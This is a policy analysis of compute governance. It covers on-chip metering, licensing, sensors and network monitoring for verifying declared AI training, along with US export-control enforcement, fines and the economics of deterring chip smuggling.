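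Sensors could help show how chips were used during the remaining hours. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. A program learned what the current looked like while the chip was idle or running a trained model, then flagged anything different. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

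At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. But a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together for weeks, so a verifier could ignore brief, isolated alarms. A harder problem is that the program needs an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator ran training while the verifier made that recording, the program could miss later training without showing a fault. The experiment used a small model, and nobody adjusted the hidden training to avoid detection.

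Kimpson describes two other 2026 studies that trained classifiers to recognise AI training and tested them on disguised work. The classifiers did well against most disguises, but one detected only 43% of AI training hidden by a method it had not been trained on.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device on each cable would hash everything that passes, and the owner would keep the original data. An auditor could later pick some hashes at random and have a secure facility check whether the declared work produced the data behind them. The owner could see every signal sent to the verifier, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

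The device wouldn't stop secret training, but it would make it hard to send the resulting model out of the building. The device would also need guards or cameras, since someone could carry the model out on a drive. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.01% were false, the chance would be 27%. The device is still a design, which the team thinks a few engineers could build in several months.

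### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four questions. Did the developer describe its work accurately? Did that work follow the rules? Did known data centres do any other work? Are there data centres that nobody declared? A cheater needs only one weak point, so if inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation under three of the questions and a 20% chance under the fourth, a careful cheater will commit the kind of violation covered by the fourth.

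They propose six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four questions.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | The verifier may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, combined with reruns | Whether the declared work explains the chips' power use and running time | Outside measurements are imprecise |
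| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may stay loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages and reports from spies | Other countries can't easily check it |

The layers of verification help most when they fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip's software could corrupt the logs of every chip of that model, but it wouldn't change the reading on a separate power meter. A rerun can show which data a developer used, which the meter can't. An employee may notice a secret project even if its records look convincing.

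The three layers that rely on people could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say the technical layers still need trusted clusters, tests that catch false training records, better estimates of how much power and time a job should take, and tamper-resistant server cases. They also want outside experts to try to break each system before a treaty depends on it. The 2026 studies of training records, current probes and network devices address some of these needs, but each covers only a small part of a working system.

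### Functions built into or attached to chips

The main hardware-enabled mechanisms differ in what they measure, what they restrict and who controls them.

| Mechanism | What it measures | What it restricts | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Operations, memory use, data transfers and power | Nothing | No separate key; the owner's software can reach the counters |
| Attestation | Which chip is running which software | Nothing by itself | The chip holds a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for it |
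| Offline licensing | Clock cycles | All use after the licence runs out | One or more regulators |
| Bandwidth limits | Data leaving a group of chips | Joining groups into a large cluster | Whoever approves the group |
| Guarantee processor | Data and instructions entering and leaving the chip | Whatever its rules forbid | Anyone from the owner to a group of governments |

The H100 chip already has counters that record its operations. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but also the weakest, because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. They would suit a country whose cloud companies mostly cooperate.

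Attestation could make such readings more credible, since a chip can sign a statement about its software and results. The UK's AI Security Institute has used related security features in a pilot with Anthropic to test one of the company's models confidentially. Ansari reported in April 2026 that these features did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which excludes all large training runs. A signed statement about one job also doesn't reveal other jobs, unless the chip's software makes it sign a statement for every job.

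**Offline licensing.** *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a system in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. The licence is a small file that names the chip and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. The chip checks that the regulator's signature is valid and the licence is unused, then counts down the cycles. At zero, it stops until the owner supplies another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week.

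The meter counts running time and can't tell training from other work. Petrie chose it because every AI chip can count cycles and the aim was only to turn chips on or off. He estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop, and that manufacturers could add it to some existing chips through a software update. More than two years later, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described enforcement mechanisms of this general type as largely policy proposals.

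**Bandwidth limits.** A slow enough connection can keep chips from training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow connection to everything else. One proposal would limit that connection to less than 1 gigabyte a second. At that speed, sending one full set of 16-bit updates for a model with 125 billion parameters would take about four minutes, but the connection could still carry millions of words of text a second. The 128 chips could therefore serve customers, but they would spend most of their time waiting if they joined an ordinary training run. On their own, they would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

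New training methods weaken this limit by exchanging updates less often. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and the INTELLECT-1 project exchanged results only every 38 minutes. On that schedule, a four-minute exchange would take only about a tenth of the time. The largest developers may still need faster links, but a regulator can't assume they always will.

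*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would seal each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. The second processors could combine their readings and sign a claim such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP", without revealing the exact figure. Their owners could also load rules that block forbidden work.

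Trying to open the case would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the chip. The processor might also require a software update about every three months, to fix security flaws and change the rules. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and support simpler rules. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the second processor would slow the chip.

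### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

Hardware is tamper-evident if interference leaves traces that an inspector can find later. It is tamper-proof if interference fails, or at least destroys whatever the intruder wanted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers tamper-evident enclosures useful where inspectors can visit and misuse doesn't have to stop immediately. They therefore suit declared data centres, but are little help against smuggling because nobody will inspect a smuggled chip.

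Tamper-proofing has often failed. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features from leading chip companies. Some products have since improved, and phones are much harder to break into than they were a decade ago. But software updates can't fix every flaw in a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

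Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. A company trying to avoid a fee will give up if cheating costs more than complying. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but repeating the delicate physical work on thousands would be very expensive and would leave evidence for inspectors to find. This argument is much weaker against software flaws, which an attacker can exploit on every chip at once, or against sabotage at the factory. Ansari regards factory sabotage as the more serious threat from governments.

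### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates his 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some appear twice because one version is further along than another.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering | Software location checks, chip registries, customer checks |
| Needs research and development | Metering on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG claims, off-switches |
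| Speculative | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically, bandwidth limits built into chips |

He puts six mechanisms at the core of a treaty. Two of them, physical inspection and controls on chip production, are largely ready. The other four are the examples in the third row of the table. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and deployment another 4 years, so chip companies that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

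Ansari's ratings are his own reading of published work, and some are already dated. He put proof of training in his third category, for ideas without working prototypes, but Liu and Sharma have since demonstrated it on small models. Deployment could also go faster than he expects if every new chip had the mechanism, because older chips quickly become a small share of the world's computing power. That share would still be enough for many forbidden training runs.

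### Locks and the people who control them

Counters, training records and sensors help an inspector detect a violation. A licence or a bandwidth limit can prevent one without an inspector present. If the servers in the Super Micro case had needed weekly licences, they would have stopped working soon after reaching China, unless someone kept obtaining licences under false pretences.

Short licences limit what a smuggler can do, but they also make honest owners more dependent on the regulator. Ten thousand smuggled H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations before a one-week licence expired, and more than 10^26 before a one-year licence expired. But if every chip needed a new licence each week, a cyberattack on the licensing office could stop lawful data centres around the world within days.

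Whoever holds the signing key can also shut down a rival's computers. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. This protects against a single stolen key or hostile government, but any group with more than a third of the votes could then block everyone's licences. Countries that buy American chips would have particular reason to object if the United States alone held the key, and they might react as China did in its dispute with Nvidia over the H20.

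Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the owner issues its own licences from a few designated chips, while the verifier watches those chips' communications. The verifier would learn which chips were in use but couldn't turn them off, so it would have to rely on diplomacy or sanctions if the owner broke the rules.

As a simpler last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that owners switch off any declared hardware whose use inspectors can't verify, and that inspectors confirm it stays off. A basic power meter is enough for that check, and no foreign government needs a key to the chips. But the owner loses the use of expensive hardware, so few governments would accept this for long if they could prove compliance in a way that gave up less.

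## The mechanisms compared, and what the three criteria leave out

An inspector with a power meter can confirm that a data centre is off, but few compute rules are that easy to check. The table gives ratings for seven kinds of rule as of December 2026. The ratings in the last row, for on-chip meters, are based on published designs because Ansari reports that no working prototypes exist.

| Mechanism | Clarity | Detectability | Independent verification |
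|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance limits | High: anyone can calculate TPP from a datasheet | High: a chip on sale is easy to obtain and time | High: a laboratory can test a sample |
| End-user conditions | Medium: they depend on ownership and what the seller knew | Low: chips can move on after delivery, and officials visit few sites | Low: sellers and buyers write most of the papers |
| Location checks | Medium: the country is plain, but Congress has not settled what counts as a check | Medium: missing replies reveal a diversion only if owners must explain them | Medium: owners can't speed up a signal, but the maker vouches for the key |
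| Cloud customer checks | Medium: some owners are hard to classify | Low: customers can use front companies | Low: the customer supplies the papers and the provider wants the sale |
| Remote-access limit | Medium: the number is exact, but not whose chips to add together | Low: customers can split rentals between operators | Low: sales records can confirm the chips but not who uses them |
| Training-computation limits | Medium: honest counts differ near the limit | Low: servers look the same whatever they compute | Low: developers report their own figures |
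| On-chip metering or licensing | High: the chip counts operations or clock cycles | Medium: it works only on chips that have it | Medium: the owner can't easily alter it, but someone else holds the key |

Rules about the chip itself get the best ratings, and rules about who uses it or for what purpose get the worst. Chip performance limits fail none of the criteria, but they don't cover what happens to a chip after the sale. End-user conditions, cloud customer checks, the remote-access limit and training limits fail both detectability and independent verification. Location checks and on-chip meters fail neither, but they can miss a chip that sends no response or has no meter.

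Location checks and end-user conditions make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A licence names the buyer and the country, and the chips' replies to location checks show whether the shipment stayed there, without relying on the buyer's paperwork. The licence can also require the buyer to explain any chip that doesn't reply. Neither measure would reveal that a new company had started using the chips in the same building.

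A training limit and an on-chip meter work together even better. The meter would replace the developer's own figure with one that the developer can't easily change, and the regulator could compare that figure with the limit. The regulator would still have to find chips without meters and decide whether to count discarded synthetic data.

Cloud customer checks do little for the remote-access limit, because a good front company defeats both.

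### Can a rule work without meeting all three?

The argument that all three criteria are necessary runs as follows.

1. If a rule is unclear, officials cannot prove that anyone broke it.
2. If nobody notices a breach, nobody can punish it.
3. If the only evidence comes from the regulated party, officials cannot trust it.
4. So officials cannot enforce a rule that fails any of the criteria.

Courts often enforce unclear rules. The Sherman Act, an American competition law from 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade" without listing which ones count, and companies have paid heavy fines for breaking it. In export control, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the largest fine the law allows, over equipment it had shipped to China from South Korea. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports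 that BIS, the US export-control agency, rejected an argument borrowed from customs law that enough work done in a country changes a product's origin.

Applied Materials settled, so no court tested BIS's interpretation, but a national court could have made a ruling that bound both sides. Two governments that disagree about a vague word in a treaty usually have no such court. A rule that is unclear about the case in dispute needs a judge whom both sides must obey, so clarity is close to necessary in a treaty but less so in domestic law.

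A violation must be detected before it can be punished, but some rules can work without punishment. A chip that stops when its licence runs out prevents unlicensed use even if nobody notices the attempt. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with about 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each of which disables an essential part unless there is a valid licence. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Someone would still have to check that factories fitted them and notice if owners learned to defeat them. The blocks can therefore replace detection for most owners, but not for a government with its own chip laboratory.

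Self-reports are also more reliable than the third premise implies, because lying can be risky. A developer that understates its training computation needs every engineer who saw the real total to keep quiet. Lying to US officials is itself a crime, and BIS's *Penalties* lists false statements among the convictions for which a company can lose its export privileges for up to ten years. Companies that report their own violations can get lower penalties, even in cases about semiconductors and China, according to Mondaq.

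A regulator can accept self-reports without checking each one if false reports are exposed often enough to deter lying. Whistleblowers can help expose them, since an engineer's testimony would be evidence independent of the report. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection. This protection would help least where the government itself is cheating and can treat an informant as a traitor.

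### When a violation stops paying

Meeting all three criteria doesn't guarantee that anyone will comply. Suppose an inspector finds 1,000 illegally exported H100s within a week and a laboratory confirms what they are. If the seller then pays a fine equal to a tenth of its profit, other sellers will conclude that smuggling is profitable even if they get caught.

Let G be the seller's gain from a violation, S the penalty and p the chance of punishment. Assume that a seller who is punished loses the gain and also pays the penalty. The seller then has a chance of 1 − p of gaining G and a chance of p of losing S, so the average result is:

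(1 − p) × G − p × S

The seller breaks even when this is zero:

p = G / (G + S)

If the chance of punishment is higher than that, the violation loses money on average. For a shipment worth V, with a profit of half its value and a fine of twice its value:

p = 0.5V / (0.5V + 2V) = 20%

A seller who hides the profit abroad and keeps it breaks even at G / S instead, or 25%. If the seller loses the gain but the fine is only half the shipment's value, the break-even point is 50%.

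The chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection, because officials also have to prove the violation and decide to act on it. If they detect half of all violations, can prove half of those and punish half of the ones they can prove, the chance of punishment is 12.5%. A seller facing a fine of twice the shipment's value would still profit on average. Estimates of AI chip smuggling vary more than tenfold, so nobody can say whether the real chance of punishment is above or below 20%.

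The formula also assumes that sellers care only about the average outcome. A large company may be more cautious than this assumes, while a front company with no assets can lose very little, however large the fine.

### What US law can impose

BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These limits date from January 2025 and still apply because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The fixed amount is greater only for transactions below about $187,000. A single server with eight AI chips usually costs more than that, so in practice the maximum fine for AI servers is twice the transaction's value.

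Small transactions can lead to proportionally larger fines. In April 2026 BIS settled with a California manufacturer that had sold about $400,000 of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports 18 violations, for which BIS could have fined the company about $6.7 million. BIS set the penalty at $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, but suspended it.

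Large settlements are also usually below the maximum. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes the Applied Materials fine as uncommon because it reached the maximum, exactly twice the value of the transactions. A seller can therefore reasonably expect a smaller fine than the formula assumes, which makes the 20% figure optimistic.

BIS's head of enforcement considers the limits too low. In testimony to Congress, Peters (2026) said that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He also cited recent successes, including a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for exporting technology to companies on the Entity List. In fiscal 2025, BIS enforcement brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeited property and restitution, more than three times its $87 million budget. But $278 million is just over half the value of the servers that prosecutors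 say went to China in about three weeks in the Super Micro case.

A bill in Congress would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to Rep. Keith Self's office in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). With a profit of half the shipment's value, that would lower the break-even chance of being caught and fined from 20% to about 11%. A House committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). Higher fines were still pending when CSIS published *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that September.

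Some other penalties matter more than fines. Individuals who deliberately break export law face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty their employer cannot take on for them. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars everyone from joining it in export deals covered by US rules. If losing those privileges cost a server maker ten times the value of the illegal shipment, on top of the fine, the break-even chance would be 4%. But companies have to believe that BIS would carry out the threat. BIS suspended the denial order in the Applied Materials settlement, and officials may hesitate to ruin a company whose products the United States needs.

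### Why fines don't deter a state

The calculation works for a smuggler who wants money, but a government may want chips for its armed forces or to catch up in AI. Suppose its gain from the chips is four times their price. Even if it lost the chips and paid a fine of twice their price when caught, it would break even at a 67% chance of being caught.

In practice, the Chinese government wouldn't pay the fine, and it would keep the chips. BIS can fine an American seller and prosecutors can charge a broker, but neither can collect from the Chinese state or remove servers from Shenzhen. The government would therefore benefit from the violation even if detection were certain.

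Strong demand from a state also makes smugglers harder to deter, because it raises the price they can charge. If a smuggler's profit rises from half the shipment's value to twice its value, the break-even chance of being caught rises from 20% to 50%. Prison still strongly deters people whom American police can arrest, so enforcement against a state depends largely on deterring the people it needs to buy, pack and ship the chips.

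A state may respond to the threat of losing something else it wants. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a cheater loses the benefits of the agreement. Losing access to licensed chip sales could be a similar threat. In November 2026 a House committee released records showing that BIS had approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". If Washington made the licences depend on stopping smuggling, a government that expected to receive that many chips legally would have a reason to stop it. But Chinese regulators have blocked imports of at least one American AI chip, the H20, so Beijing may not see losing the licences as much of a penalty.

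### The Table of Eleven

Lawmakers in other fields have longer checklists. The Dutch "Table of Eleven", which Dick Ruimschotel developed with the country's Ministry of Justice in the 1990s, lists 11 factors that affect whether people obey a rule. The ministry's *De ‘Tafel van elf’, een veelzijdig instrument* (2004) recommends applying it to one group of people and a few central violations at a time.

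Five of the factors would matter even if the government never checked: knowledge of the rule, the costs and benefits of obeying it, acceptance of the policy, respect for authority, and control by people outside government. The other six concern enforcement: the chances of being reported to the authorities, inspected, caught during an inspection, and penalized, how well inspectors choose their targets, and how severe the penalty is.

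Clarity is part of knowing the rule, and detectability covers reports, inspections, detection and the choice of targets. Independent verification is not listed separately, but the ministry's questions about detection include whether records are hard to falsify. The three criteria therefore barely cover penalties, or why people might comply without them.

The ministry classes physical obstacles, such as fences and speed bumps, under the costs of breaking a rule rather than detection. A lock on a chip also belongs under costs. Legal sales affect this factor too, because a buyer who can get a licensed chip will pay less for a smuggled one.

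American rules that bind foreign companies have particular difficulty winning acceptance. France's AI Commission criticised the 2023 US executive order for reinforcing American dominance (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). If an ally objected to a reporting rule, a Chinese company is unlikely to feel any duty to obey an export ban aimed at its own country.

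The table also leaves out some factors. Parker and Nielsen's *Compliance* expands it to 14 questions, adding the company's business model and its capacity to comply. They note that expertise makes a company better both at following a rule and at getting round it. Nvidia's engineers, for example, could calculate TPP exactly, which also let them design chips just below the limit.

### Willingness, reach and staff

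Officials may have proof of a violation and still not act. The Dutch ministry's guidance on the chance of a penalty covers how easy a violation is to prove and whether officials tolerate violations or drop cases. The ministry also says that a quick penalty has more effect than a late one.

In February 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga complained that Congress was still waiting to learn TSMC's penalty over AI chips that had reached Huawei. He called the case the worst export-control violation in American history (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*). TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American companies need, so a crippling penalty would hurt the United States as well.

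Diplomacy can also take priority over enforcement. In September 2025 BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, which would greatly extend the reach of the Entity List. It then paused the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* (2026) predicts that BIS will need its extra enforcement resources if the rule takes effect. The pause may be a good bargain, but while it lasts, BIS won't penalize anyone under the rule, however strong the evidence.

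Scissors and Wong (2026) go further in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accusing Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reply that the government has charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling and raised export-control penalties eighteen-fold compared with the previous administration. A few very large settlements could account for much of that rise. The record suggests that officials will act against smugglers and some large manufacturers, but not that they will act whenever they have the evidence.

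American officials also need help abroad. The two departments say that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and that BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The charges over orders for Megaspeed came in December 2026, 18 months after the visit. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the investigation.

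BIS can put pressure on a foreign company without entering its building. If BIS expects a violation, it can suspend the company's export privileges for up to 180 days without first hearing the company's side, though this matters only if the company plans to buy again.

Local governments can do more if they want to. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Sen. Cotton's office (2025) credited Malaysia with starting to crack down on diversion and proposed that the United States help Malaysia check who owns new data centres. But Malaysia wants data-centre investment, so its officials have some reason not to investigate too closely.

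BIS has had more leads than its investigators can follow up, according to Torres Trade Law. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions. More staff would increase the chances of inspection and proof, but more cases would end in penalties only if prosecutors and foreign governments also did more.

BIS could also use some of the money to find out how much smuggling it misses. The Dutch ministry recommends choosing some inspections at random, because inspections of suspicious companies can't show how common violations are overall. If BIS checked 100 randomly chosen deliveries of AI chips and five were missing, the true share of missing deliveries would probably be between 2% and 11%. Officials could then see how close the share of diversions they punish is to 20%.
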